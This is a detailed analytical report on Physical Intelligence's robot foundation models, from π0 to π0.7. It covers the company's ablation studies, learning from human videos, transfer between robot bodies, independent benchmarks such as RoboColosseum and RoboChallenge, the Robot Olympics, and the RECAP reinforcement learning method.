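The researchers also trained a model on recordings from the test rooms, but without the broader training on other robots, the web and other tasks. It did significantly worse than π0.5. This supports the company's premise that a general model can beat a specialist model at the specialist's own job. It isn't a full test, because the researchers didn't spend an equal budget on collecting more data for the specialist model.

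To test the robot with new objects, the team placed five items on a counter and told it to move one. They put the correct item farther away than the others, so a model that ignored the instruction would choose correctly only about 20% of the time. Some trials used kinds of objects absent from the robot recordings, such as a funnel, a pill bottle and safety goggles. The model got better at choosing and moving these as the number of training locations grew, but it improved faster with new examples of familiar kinds, such as another pair of scissors.

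### Which data mattered

Black and colleagues retrained π0.5 several times, leaving out a different part of the data each time. Its scores on the four chores fell significantly without the recordings of stationary arms in other homes. They also fell without the laboratory recordings of other robots and tasks, and fell further without both. The wheeled robots had therefore learned a lot from recordings of robots with different bodies.

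Leaving out the web data made no significant difference to the average score on the chores, but it made the model much worse at following instructions about unfamiliar kinds of objects.

Recordings of people talking a robot through its work made up only about 11% of the examples used to train the model to choose steps for the wheeled robots, yet the model did significantly worse without them.

In another test, an expert chose the steps for π0.5, and the robot did no better than when the model chose its own, so most of the remaining failures in these rooms probably came from carrying out the steps. GPT-4, a general language model from OpenAI, was the worst at choosing steps, even when given a description of the task and a list of common steps. Its result is a poor guide to what today's far more capable language models could do.

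The failures that Black and colleagues describe at least partly fit this explanation. Unfamiliar drawer handles caused repeated trouble, and some cabinets were physically hard for the robot to open. When the robot was wiping up a spill, its arm sometimes hid the spill from the camera. But the model also made poor choices, such as opening and closing a drawer several times while putting things away.

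### Learning from videos of people

Recording in a hundred homes with a wheeled robot is slow, so a faster source of data would help a great deal. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested whether π0.5 could learn from people doing tasks by hand. The people wore a camera on their head and one on each wrist. The team recorded five hours of egg sorting and three hours of each of three other tasks, 14 hours in total.

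Software tracked each hand in the videos and converted its path into robot gripper movements. The researchers then fine-tuned π0.5 on an equal mix of these videos and robot recordings of the most similar task. They compared it with a version fine-tuned only on the robot recordings. Each test had 20 to 40 attempts.

| Task | What only the videos showed | Robot recordings alone | With videos of people |
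|---|---|---|---|
| Putting spice bottles on a rack | The kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying jewellery on a dresser | The bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | Some of the objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs into cartons | The rule of sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

The spice and dresser figures count only full successes. The table-clearing score measures how many objects ended up in the right place, and the egg score measures how accurately the robot sorted. Without the videos, the robot could pack eggs but had not learned to sort them by colour, so its 57% was close to the 50% that guessing would produce.

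The improvement with the spices is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The dresser result is less certain, because with 20 attempts per model it would mean 10 successes instead of 5, which could easily happen by chance. The same success rates over 40 attempts would be more convincing.

The videos helped only after broad pre-training. Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with models pre-trained on none, 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the combinations of places and tasks in the company's recordings of the test robots, and with a model pre-trained on the full π0.5 mix, which adds many other robots. With no robot pre-training or only 25%, the videos gave no benefit, and they may have hurt performance on the dresser task. The benefit became clear at 75% and was larger when pre-training also included the other robots.

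The researchers' explanation is that a narrowly trained model treats a human hand and a robot gripper as unrelated. To check this, they compared the numbers the model computes internally when it processes recordings of people and of robots. The two sets of numbers formed separate groups when the model had little pre-training, and overlapped more as pre-training became broader. If the model represents "hand picks up egg" and "gripper picks up egg" in a similar way, what it learns from one can affect how it does the other. The result is consistent with the researchers' explanation, but it doesn't prove that the overlap caused the improvement.

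This may matter more to the company than the scores, because it suggests that the recordings it has already paid for make cheaper kinds of data more useful. On the egg and dresser tasks, videos of people worked nearly as well as a similar amount of new data from the test robot, but for clearing tables, the test robot's data was clearly better. About seven and a half hours of table clearing recorded on a different robot helped in much the same way as the videos.

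But the experiment was very different from learning from YouTube videos. The people repeated set tasks and kept their hands in view. For the spice and dresser tasks, they also filmed in the same kitchen and bedroom where the robot would work. A customer would still need someone to come and record, though with a camera instead of a robot. The software couldn't reliably measure how far a hand was open, so the model had to learn when to close its gripper from robot data alone. This partly supports Rodney Brooks's argument about what videos leave out.

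### One model against the specialists

π0.7 is the latest model that Physical Intelligence lists among its research. Ai and colleagues first compared it with models that specialised in one job each. On making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, π0.7 had about the same success rate as the π\*0.6 specialists, which the company had trained with reinforcement learning. It also achieved more successes per hour than they did on boxes and on the most difficult laundry. It came close to other specialists on jobs such as making a peanut butter sandwich, peeling vegetables and changing a bin bag.

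So one model can hold many skills without getting worse at any of them, which some earlier models couldn't do. But this isn't generalisation, because all of these jobs were in π0.7's training data, which included recordings of the π\*0.6 specialists at work. The company had to train those specialists first, one for each job, so the result doesn't show that a general model makes specialists unnecessary.

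The researchers also tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. They used 14 scenarios, each with three to six instructions such as tidying items or cleaning up a spill. π0.7 followed far more of the instructions than π0.5 and π0.6 did.

Some other instructions contradicted the model's training. In the training data, robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. The researchers told the robot to put seven dishes and utensils in the bin and five pieces of rubbish in the tub. π0.7 did much better than the earlier models, which tended to repeat what they had learned. In a second test, the robot had to move food from the microwave to the fridge after learning only the reverse. π0.7 needed the generated pictures of the next step to succeed at this.

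These tests cover a small but useful kind of new task, in which the objects and movements are familiar but the model can't succeed by repeating a memorized sequence.

### Folding clothes with different arms

To test new bodies, Ai and colleagues chose tasks that the company had recorded on one type of robot and tried them on another.

| Task | Robot in the recordings | Robot in the test | Result |
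|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | Several types | Small, with two arms | π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7 all did well |
| Putting a pouch in a backpack and stacking food containers | Two large UR5e arms | Small, with two arms | π0.5 did very poorly, but π0.6 and π0.7 did well |
| Putting shirts in a bag | Small, with two arms | One UR5e arm | π0.7 did much better than the others |
| Folding towels and T-shirts | Small, with two arms | Two UR5e arms | π0.7 succeeded, and did even better with pictures of the next step |

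The UR5e is an industrial arm, much longer and heavier than those on the small robot. In the two-armed setup, the arms stand at the sides of the table instead of along one edge. They also receive 20 commands per second instead of 50. Because of these differences, a model that replayed the small robot's movements would fail.

π0.7 changed its technique. The people who recorded folding on the small robot often tilted the gripper and pressed the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e arms, π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits their position better. When it bagged shirts, it used a single arm to pick up each shirt and drop it in, whereas the small robot had needed its second arm to hold the bag open.

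For a human comparison, the researchers recruited 10 of the company's most experienced teleoperators, who had steered robots for an average of 375 hours. They all knew the small robot well, but none had folded a shirt with the UR5e arms. Each made three attempts without practice, starting with a shirt flat on the table.

| | Average score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced teleoperators | 90.9% | 80.6% |
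| π0.7 with pictures of the next step | 85.6% | 80% |

(Thirty equally weighted attempts can't give exactly 80.6%, since 24 successes would be 80% and 25 would be 83.3%. The researchers may have counted an extra attempt.)

This is the strongest evidence so far that the company's models can carry a delicate skill from one robot to another. Such a transfer could let the company record a task on light, cheap arms and then run it on heavy industrial ones that are hard to steer.

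The match with people is less impressive than it sounds, though. The teleoperators made only thirty attempts, so their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 91%. They were also trying the task for the first time on an awkward machine. They would probably do better after a day of practice, and a business would care about that result.

The arms weren't new to π0.7 either. They were among the least common robots in its training data, but the company had recorded other tasks on them, including the backpack and food containers. The model had learned to fold on one robot and to control the UR5e arms in other jobs, and it combined the two. This is an achievement, but it doesn't show that a model can control a robot that wasn't in its training data. Hausman's general model would eventually have to do that, or at least learn to do it from very little data.

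### Tasks that nobody recorded on purpose

Ai and colleagues also tested π0.7 on tasks for which the company had collected no recordings. Some were short, such as pressing down the plunger of a coffee maker, scooping rice into a cooker, spinning a desk fan and wiping a pair of headphones. π0.7 could do these from a plain instruction. Adding generated pictures of the next step made little difference.

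The researchers tested whether this ability came from variety in the training data. They trained one version of the model without the 20% of robot data that covered the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%. Both had the same amount of data, but the version without the most varied data did much worse on the new tasks. This supports the company's decision to record many jobs instead of perfecting one, as well as Sergey Levine's argument about the welding robot.

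Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data, but only 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. At those rates, it fails at least twice as often in the unfamiliar cases.

Longer tasks were harder. When the researchers told a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it made a few false starts and completed only part of the job. It did much better when a coach gave it the steps one by one, and better still with pictures of the next step. Coaching also worked for emptying an air fryer and for toasting a bagel, which takes seven steps. The earlier models did very poorly even with a coach, because they couldn't follow the unfamiliar instructions.

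Having an expert choose the steps greatly improved performance on these new tasks, though it hadn't helped π0.5 with familiar household chores. Apparently, π0.7 can make many of the movements a new job needs but can't yet work out the right order for them.

The order of the steps is fairly easy to teach. On five new tasks, robots that had learned the steps from the coaches' instructions did roughly as well alone as they had with a coach. Nobody had to steer a robot to record any of these tasks. A customer could perhaps teach a robot by talking to it, which would make adding a new use much cheaper, as the company's business plan requires.

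Rewording the prompt can also help. Machine Herald (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that success on the air fryer task rose from 5% to 95% after researchers spent about half an hour refining the prompt. Unlike in live coaching, the words stay the same during each attempt. If the figure is typical, many failures that seem to show a lack of skill are really caused by poor instructions. But it comes from one task, and the researchers improved the prompt by watching that same task go wrong. The general range of 60% to 80% is a better guide to what a customer should expect from something new.

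### Was the air fryer really new?

It is hard to prove that a task is absent from a very large collection of recordings. As a precaution, Ai and colleagues left recordings of their own generalisation tests out of the training data, because the model could otherwise have practised on earlier attempts at the same tasks.

Ai and colleagues also searched the data for air fryers. In their announcement of π0.7, they say they eventually found two of the company's own recordings, in which a robot pushed an air fryer's basket closed, and material involving a different arm in DROID, the open collection of robot recordings. They describe these recordings as quite different from what the model did in the test.

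The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* disagrees. In the DROID video, an arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is almost the same task as putting a sweet potato inside. The article compares the problem to *data contamination* in language models, where test questions, or very similar ones, appear in the training text.

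The Decoder is right that the task was less new than the company suggested. But the DROID video shows a different robot in a different room, and π0.7 had to carry out the movements with its own arms. A model that had only memorised recordings couldn't have done that. The result is better evidence that the model can generalise to a new robot and place than to a new task.

A search can also miss relevant recordings, because somebody may have labelled one wrongly or a robot may have handled a similar drawer while doing another job. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't determine with certainty which tasks are new. They argue that this makes little practical difference, because a user whose robot does what they asked doesn't care whether the solution is new or combines familiar parts.

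That is true for a task that works, but the source of the skill matters a great deal for the next task. If π0.7 can load an air fryer only because a similar recording happened to exist, it may fail at an equally simple job that has no such recording, and nobody can tell in advance which jobs those are. Lucy Shi, a researcher at the company, says in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, a reprint of TechCrunch's article, that it is very hard to find out where the model's knowledge comes from "or where it will succeed or fail". A company that sells robots needs to know where the model will fail before it promises a customer that a robot will work.

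### What company-run trials can show

These experiments are most reliable as comparisons between the company's own models. The models attempted the same tasks, and in the π0.5 trials the testers alternated between models. If a model does worse after the researchers remove part of its data, the company's choice of tasks is unlikely to explain the whole difference. So there is good evidence that variety in training and data from other robots both help, and that π0.7 follows unfamiliar instructions better than π0.5.

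The actual scores are weaker evidence of what a customer would get. Physical Intelligence chose the tasks, built the mock rooms and had its own experienced staff run the robots. It also removed some of the π0.5 attempts that ended early because of robot faults or lack of time. Removing those attempts is reasonable when measuring a model, but a customer would have to deal with the faults.

The number of attempts can also be misleading. We can learn a lot about one kitchen from ten attempts in it, but it is still only one kitchen. The real-home test of π0.5 covered three homes, so we can't infer how often the model would fail in a fourth with dark worktops or stiff drawers. Black and colleagues also don't say whether their testers knew which model was running, whereas Generalist AI hid this from its evaluators. Knowing the model could influence a tester who has to judge whether someone would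 call a bed "very neatly" made.

None of this gives much reason to think the results are false. The improvement from π0.5 to π0.7 appears across many different tasks, and the researchers openly report that success drops on new ones. Skill at familiar chores clearly carries over to new homes, and skill carries over quite well to new combinations of familiar tasks and robots. The evidence for entirely new tasks is promising but hard to interpret, and these experiments provide almost no evidence about entirely new robots.

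A better test would let outsiders choose the challenges after the company had finished training the model. They could pick 20 ordinary homes and 30 jobs, for 600 attempts, and use a type of robot that the company had never recorded. Some jobs would involve appliances that the testers had built themselves, so that no similar recording could exist. Nobody would coach the robot or adjust its prompt, and only finished jobs would count. To measure how much the success rate dropped, the testers would also run jobs that the model had been trained on, using a familiar robot.

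If π0.7 or a later model did nearly as well in the unfamiliar homes, with the new robot and the new appliances, as it did under familiar conditions, that would settle the question in the company's favour. If it did well only when its training data included something similar, Physical Intelligence would have a model that combines old skills well but needs new recordings for much of what customers want. The testers could then measure how many hours of recordings or coaching it took to raise the success rate on each failed job above 90%. The business plan would still work if each job took a few hours, but if each took hundreds, Goldberg's data gap would become a recurring cost for the company.

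## How the models do in tests set or run by outsiders

Outside researchers have been able to run π0 since February 2025 and π0.5 since September 2025, when Physical Intelligence published each model's weights. They have had access to newer models only since October 2026, through the trial API. Most independent results are therefore about older models. π0.5 was 17 months old when researchers began the largest test so far.

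### New rooms without extra training

GRASP Lab's *Evaluating π0 in the Wild* describes more than 300 trials in a kitchen at the University of Pennsylvania. The team used a version of π0 that outputs FAST tokens and that Physical Intelligence had fine-tuned on the DROID recordings of Franka arms. They added no data of their own and made up tasks as they went. The robot picked up transparent bottles, found a toy fish lying on a colourful board game, and poured water into a bowl.

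The team estimated that the model succeeded 20% to 50% of the time on simple tasks, though this isn't a proper average because the testers chose tasks out of curiosity. The team still considered the model a major advance, because roboticists had never before been able to download someone else's controller and expect it to work on their own robot. The university had some connection with Physical Intelligence, which thanked two Penn researchers, among others, for demonstration videos when it released π0.

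The robot often froze halfway through a task. Once it took hold of a drawer handle and stopped. In most of the training images that show a gripper on a handle, the robot isn't moving, so the model's most likely prediction was to do nothing. It also misjudged height and didn't lift a bottle high enough to clear the rim of a bowl, so it pushed the bowl along the table. It pressed too hard on a person's finger but gripped a heavy bottle too weakly, which fits Rodney Brooks's argument about touch.

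Small changes in wording had a large effect. The robot never managed to close a toy toilet on the table when told to "close the toilet", but always did when told to "close the white lid of the toilet". When the testers typed nonsense, it picked up marker pens, which make up about a sixth of the objects in DROID.

Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) organised a more systematic comparison, *RoboArena*, at seven universities. A tester arranges a scene, writes an instruction and has the robot try the task with two models in turn, without knowing which models they are. The tester then scores each model's progress from 0 to 100 and picks the better one. The first round had 612 of these comparisons, and the testers also ran the other five models on every task, for 4,284 attempts in total.

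The FAST version of π0 performed best. But all seven models were built on π0 or on PaliGemma, the Google model π0 is based on, so the test compared training methods more than competitors. Sergey Levine, Chelsea Finn and Karl Pertsch worked on both RoboArena and π0.5, although hiding the models' names limits any bias. The models were better at picking up and placing objects than at wiping, folding cloth or following instructions with several steps.

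In June 2026, RoboArena's maintainers announced that they had found evidence of manipulation and changed their procedures, according to Backlist's *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* (2026). *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains that some teams volunteered to test models but often didn't finish the comparisons they received. The maintainers now mark models that have few results. Spirit AI's model, which was competing for first place, had this mark, though a small sample isn't evidence of cheating.

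### Training on the testers' own tasks

Physical Intelligence expects most customers to fine-tune its models, so tests that allow fine-tuning are closer to how most customers would use the models. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 30 table-top tasks with four types of robot. The team provided up to 1,000 demonstrations of each task and gave each model ten attempts at it. Most of the team worked at Dexmal, which now sells a competing API.

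π0.5 had the best results, with a success rate of about 43%. π0 reached 28%, and Microsoft's CogACT 12%. π0.5 stacked bowls, stacked coloured blocks and turned on a tap in all ten attempts, but it failed every attempt at seven other tasks, including making a sandwich, watering a plant and wiping a table.

Tasks that needed memory were the hardest, with an average success rate of 5% across all the models. In one, the robot had to press three buttons in order, but the scene looks much the same after each press and the models received only the current image. Tasks with soft materials averaged 8%. Physical Intelligence has since added memory to its models, which should help with the buttons, but π0.5 doesn't have it.

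Yakefu and colleagues normally trained a separate model for each task. A group of student volunteers instead trained one π0.5 model for all the tasks on each type of robot, and its success rate was 18%. The volunteers used only about 50 demonstrations per task, so the comparison isn't a fair test of whether one model can do many jobs. The combined model did better than the separate models on a few tasks, such as clearing a dining table. Wizwand's *Overall Robotic Manipulation on Table30 RoboChallenge* lists the volunteers' 18% for π0.5 and shows that a newer model, DM0, had reached 37.3% on the same 30 tasks by February 2026.

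The newest and largest test is more favourable to π0.5. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared five vision-language-action models between 17 September and 28 October 2026. For the fine-tuning part, they recorded 100 demonstrations of each of 20 tasks, trained every model on them, and gave each model 25 attempts per task.

| Robot | π0.5's average success rate | Rank among five models | π0.5's weakest task |
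|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101, a cheap single arm | 77.6% | Second | Cube and drawer, 48% |
| Franka, a research arm | 84.0% | First | Closing a laptop, 68% |
| YAM, with two arms | 93.6% | First | Stacking cups, 72% |
| Unitree G1, a humanoid | 0% | Fourth, by partial progress | All five tasks, 0% |

Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 led on the SO-101 with 82.4%, but a difference of five points is within the margin of error. π0.5 was well ahead on the Franka and YAM robots, where its nearest rivals succeeded 54% and 75% of the time. π0.5 is an open model from early 2025, yet it was still the best available starting point for these two common types of robot. That supports the company's claim that broad pre-training is valuable, but it also makes π0.5 a strong free alternative to the company's paid models.

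None of the five models completed any of the tasks on the humanoid. People had recorded 100 demonstrations of each task by steering the same robot, so its hardware could do them. The result fits Karol Hausman's view that intelligence holds robots back more than hardware does, but it also shows that π0.5 is far from being able to control every kind of robot.

### Unfamiliar tasks in 2026

In the other part of RoboColosseum, testers chose their own tasks at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. The models had learned from recordings of the same type of robot but got no demonstrations of the chosen tasks. As in RoboArena, testers compared two unnamed models at a time, making 5,699 comparisons in total.

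π0.5 did much worse here. Among the five vision-language-action models, it came last on the Franka arm and fourth on the YAM robot. MolmoAct2, which several of the RoboColosseum researchers had helped to build, did best in all six categories of task, such as opening things or handling cloth. The SO-101 and YAM recordings also came from the MolmoAct2 project, which may have given that model an advantage.

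No model succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category. Across all models, the success rate was 30.7% on tasks that people rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty and 0.4% on tasks rated 9 or 10.

A high rank can therefore go with a low success rate. Nguyen and colleagues estimate an ability *θ* for each model and a difficulty *β* for each task, and calculate the chance of success as:

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*θ* − *β*))

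A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. If its ability is 2 points lower, the chance is about 12%. The public ranking converts ability to a scale like the one used to rate chess players, where one point of ability equals about 174 rating points. On a hard task that one model completes 10% of the time, a model rated 100 points higher would succeed only about 16.5% of the time.

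The researchers also let three general AI models control the robots: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7. In 901 direct comparisons with the specialised robot models, the general models made more progress 394 times and less progress 265 times, and the rest were ties. On average, Claude made 12.1 percentage points more progress than the specialised models and GPT-6 made 11.0 points more, while Grok made 7.5 points less.

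Companies that make general models might also compete with Physical Intelligence at controlling a robot's movements, at least on unfamiliar tasks. That would be a more serious threat than a chatbot that only plans the steps. But the general models weren't included in the fine-tuning test, where π0.5 did so well, so we can't tell whether they could match it on a job with 100 demonstrations.

### Tests in simulation

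Simulated tests are easy to repeat, but their scores can be misleading. LIBERO, a popular set of simulated table-top tasks, tests models in scenes almost identical to those in their training data, and leading models score above 90%. Two research teams published harder versions in 2025. LIBERO-PRO changed the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings, and scores fell from above 90% to zero in the most general setting. LIBERO-Plus found that modest changes, such as a different camera angle, could reduce success from 95% to below 30%. Changing the instruction often made little difference, because the models mostly ignored it.

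Nvidia's RoboLab tests models on 120 simulated tasks that they have not practised. Earlier in 2026, π0.5 was second on the RoboLab leaderboard, just behind one of Nvidia's own models. It is now fifteenth of 21, with a success rate of 28.0%, according to Nvidia. The original π0 scores 5.0%. The leader, AMP1, scores 86.0%, and the runner-up scores 57.1%. Both are agents built on language models, which is consistent with the RoboColosseum result. The best vision-language-action model scores 49.2%.

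Nvidia competes with Physical Intelligence, but there is little sign that it designed RoboLab's tasks to suit its own models, since its GR00T N1.6 scores only 7.2%. Nvidia also reports that models rank in much the same order on RoboLab as on RoboArena, which uses real robots.

On MolmoSpaces, another simulated test with a wider range of tasks, π0.5 succeeds 20.5% of the time, compared with 30.8% for Multiverse Computing's smaller version of the model. Both figures come from Multiverse, as reported by AIAIAI.FYI.

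### The Robot Olympics

Physical Intelligence has also attempted tasks chosen by an outsider, Benjie Holson. His list of hard household tasks, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, came out in September 2025 and has five categories, each with a bronze, silver and gold task. Holson argued that robots would need new techniques to become generally useful. At the time, he thought home robots were 15 years away, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

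Physical Intelligence published its attempt less than four months later, on 22 December 2025, in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics*. It fine-tuned a model based on π0.6, the successor to π0.5, with less than nine hours of data for most tasks.

| Category | Hardest task completed | Medal claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | Going through a self-closing door with a lever handle | Gold |
| Laundry | Turning a sock inside out | Silver |
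| Tools | Using a key | Gold |
| Fingertips | Picking up mock dog mess with a bag | Silver |
| Wet work | Washing a greasy pan | Gold |

The robot couldn't do the other two gold tasks with its standard grippers, which were too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and couldn't peel an orange. It peeled one with a metal tool, but this broke Holson's rules, so the company didn't count it.

A medal means the robot managed the task, though not necessarily reliably. The average success rate was 52%, and the average progress score was 72%. The company tested its own robots and decided what counted as success. It also made small changes to the tasks, such as having the robot pick up the key from a table instead of taking it from a person.

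To measure the value of pre-training, the company fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model for the same tasks. That model never succeeded and averaged 9% progress. Pre-training on robot data raised the success rate from zero to about half. To show that its pre-training was better than a competitor's, the company would need a comparison with another robot model.

The result is also evidence against the strongest form of Brooks's argument. Holson had included the peanut butter and window-cleaning tasks because he thought they needed a sense of force, and the key and sock tasks because he thought they needed hands with many fingers. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes him as writing, "I was wrong on all those counts." The robot had only cameras and simple grippers. A sense of touch might still have helped it succeed more than half the time.

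Some of Holson's readers complained that a robot could pass the cleaning tasks by waving a sponge. In his second set of challenges, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, he added a task to check whether the robot really cleans up ketchup. He also asked for robots that could catch a thrown egg and separate the yolk from the white, tasks that require speed and a delicate touch.

### Why these results differ from the company's own

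Physical Intelligence reported that π0.5 had a 94% success rate in one of the company's own tests, under conditions that weren't in the training data. Outsiders have measured success rates from 0% to 94% for the same model, so most of the variation must come from differences between the tests.

Fine-tuning on the right data makes the biggest difference. On the Franka arm, π0.5 ranked last on unfamiliar tasks but first after fine-tuning on 100 demonstrations per task. The amount of data doesn't fully explain the results, though, because π0.5 did far better in RoboColosseum with 100 demonstrations per task than in RoboChallenge with up to 1,000. RoboChallenge had more tasks that required memory or precise placement. The RoboColosseum team also recorded its demonstrations with the same robots and in the same places that it later used for testing. A customer could do this too, but would have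 to record new demonstrations if the results didn't carry over to its next site.

The company got its high scores in unfamiliar homes with robots it had designed its data collection around. The Penn team and the RoboArena testers used a different arm and different cameras, and the model's training data for that arm came mainly from the DROID dataset.

Results also depend on how attempts are scored. In RoboChallenge, which awards points for partial progress, π0.5 earned about 62% of the available points but completed only 43% of its attempts. Many of the company's published scores also include partial credit.

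The people running the test can change the result too. Yakefu and colleagues compared testers who had recorded the training data, testers who were new to the task, and the models' own developers. The developers got higher success rates, partly because they learned where to put a box to make the robot more likely to succeed. To prevent this, the researchers had testers line up the objects with a photograph on the screen. Alternating between models, as the π0.5 team did, doesn't stop testers from choosing easy positions for all of them.

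When a model fails a task, it can also be hard to tell whether the model or the robot is at fault. To help separate the two, *RoboDojo* (2026) has expert teleoperators, each with more than 1,500 hours of experience, attempt the same 18 tasks on the same robots as the models. If the experts succeed at a task where a model fails, the robot is physically capable of doing it.

Physical Intelligence's newer models are probably better than the ones outsiders have tested. The changes in π0.7 address several failures outsiders found, such as losing track of steps. But competitors have also improved since 2025, and a test such as RoboColosseum would have to include π0.7 to show whether the company is still ahead.

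## Can the robots work reliably enough to be paid for?

Outside tests have mostly measured whether a robot can do a task at all. A business that pays for a robot also needs it to do the task thousands of times, at a useful speed and with little help. Physical Intelligence wrote in its announcement of π\*0.6 that getting a robot to succeed half of the time isn't hard, but "it's very hard to get it to succeed every time".

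Small failure rates add up over a long job. If building and packing a box takes 50 steps, and any mistake ruins the job, a robot that completes each step 99% of the time finishes only about 61% of the boxes:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

To finish 95% of the boxes, the robot would have to cut its mistakes from one step in 100 to about one in 1,000. It could get the same result at its current error rate if it fixed nine out of ten mistakes itself.

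Imitation learning is a poor way to reach this level because demonstrations include few recoveries from mistakes and do not train a robot to work faster than the people it copies. Physical Intelligence has therefore developed two reinforcement learning methods that let a robot practise.

### How RECAP works

The first method, RECAP, produced π\*0.6 in November 2025. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) explain it in *π\*0.6*. They start with a model pre-trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and then train it for one job:

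1. People demonstrate the job by teleoperation, and the researchers fine-tune the model on the recordings.
2. The robot tries the job by itself. During some attempts, an expert watches and takes over when something goes wrong. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. A second, smaller model, called a *value function*, learns from all the recordings to estimate how much work is left at any moment.
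4. The computer uses these estimates to label each movement "positive" or "negative", depending on how much it helped.
5. The researchers train the policy on all the recordings, good and bad, together with their labels. When the robot is working, the label in the prompt is set to "positive".

They can then repeat steps 2 to 5 with the improved policy.

The value function measures the remaining work in movements, and it gives a very low score to situations that lead to failure. The *advantage* of what the robot has just done is the progress it made minus the time it took:

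advantage = work left before − work left after − movements used

Suppose the value function estimates that a half-built box needs another 1,000 movements. One second and 50 movements later, the estimate is 930. The advantage is 1,000 − 930 − 50 = +20, so the robot is ahead of its expected pace. If a flap had sprung open and the new estimate were 980, the advantage would be −30. These scores give the model much more information than a single mark at the end of a ten-minute attempt, because they show which moments helped.

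The researchers usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's own work counts as positive. For folding T-shirts, which the robot already did reliably but slowly, they lowered the share to about 10% so that the model would learn from only the fastest work. They always count experts' corrections as positive, which assumes that those corrections are good.

Asking for "positive" movements changes the policy's behaviour through Bayes' rule, a formula for updating probabilities:

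P(movement | positive) = P(movement) × P(positive | movement) ÷ P(positive)

Suppose a robot approaches a cup from the left 80% of the time and from the right 20% of the time. Approaches from the left get a positive label 25% of the time, and approaches from the right 75%, so 35% of all approaches are positive (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75). When prompted for a positive movement, the robot approaches from the right about 43% of the time (0.15 ÷ 0.35). It has shifted towards the better option while keeping what it learned earlier, and another round of practice can shift it further.

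Human corrections alone weren't enough. Amin and colleagues point out that taking over from a moving robot is disruptive, and that even experts can't do it consistently. Corrections help with large mistakes, such as dropping a cup, but do little to make the robot faster. To get faster, the robot needs to learn from its own attempts.

### Espresso, laundry and boxes

The researchers compared the final π\*0.6 policies with versions that they had fine-tuned only on demonstrations. A success had to meet a time limit.

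| Task | Time limit | Practice attempts | Result after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a T-shirt or shorts | 200 seconds | 600, without corrections | Over 90% success, with throughput up by about half |
| Folding varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | 450 alone and 287 with corrections | Less than 90% success, with throughput more than doubled |
| Making a double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 alone and 429 with corrections | Over 90% success, with throughput more than doubled |
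| Building, labelling and stacking a box | 600 seconds | 1,200 alone and 720 with corrections | About 90% success at folding and at labelling, with throughput doubled |

The failure rate also fell by about half on the laundry and espresso tasks where throughput more than doubled. To test whether the method itself mattered, Amin and colleagues used the same data to train policies for folding T-shirts with two established reinforcement learning methods, AWR and PPO. Both had far lower throughput than RECAP.

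RECAP can also correct a specific recurring mistake. The researchers laid an orange T-shirt on the table in a position that often led the earlier policy to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot folded it correctly 97% of the time. A customer whose robot keeps making the same mistake might find this more useful than a small improvement in average performance.

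The company also ran the robots for long periods. One made espresso for 13 hours, another folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, and a third built boxes that a factory used for its packaging. These runs are good evidence that the hardware and software can keep going, but Amin and colleagues don't say how many drinks the espresso robot spoiled.

Even with a 90% success rate, a café robot that took the full 200 seconds for every attempt would make 18 attempts an hour and fail at nearly two of them. Someone would have to be nearby to clean up, and that person could perhaps make the coffee instead. The success rate for boxes may be lower than the table suggests. If the 90% for labelling counts only boxes the robot had already folded, about 81% (0.9 × 0.9) were both folded and labelled, before any failures in stacking.

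Practice takes robot time and human labor. If each of the 843 espresso attempts lasted 200 seconds, they took about 47 hours of robot time. The 1,920 box attempts could have taken up to 320 hours, or 10 minutes each, shared among three robots. People also had to judge the attempts, correct some of them and reset the scene, as Amin and colleagues acknowledge. The company says it fixed its coffee robot with 30 to 50 corrected attempts, but those addressed a single fault, and the whole job took many more.

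Throughput on the box task fell after the first round of practice, then doubled after the second. A chain with hundreds of identical coffee machines could easily justify this practice, but a single café probably couldn't, unless a policy trained elsewhere worked on its machine.

### Practising only the hardest part

RECAP retrains the whole model on large batches of recordings. In March 2026 the company introduced a lighter method for jobs where a few seconds decide the outcome. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested it on driving a small screw, fastening a zip tie, plugging in a network cable and plugging in a charger.

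Driving the screw shows why precision is difficult. The robot holds the screwdriver about 10 centimetres from its tip, so turning the gripper by 1° moves the tip by about 1.7 millimetres. The tip has to be less than a millimetre from the right place.

Xu and colleagues first fine-tuned π0.6 on 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations of each task. They also trained an added part to compress what the model computes from the camera images into one short list of numbers, the *RL token*. To ensure the list kept the important information, they trained another part to reconstruct the original numbers from it.

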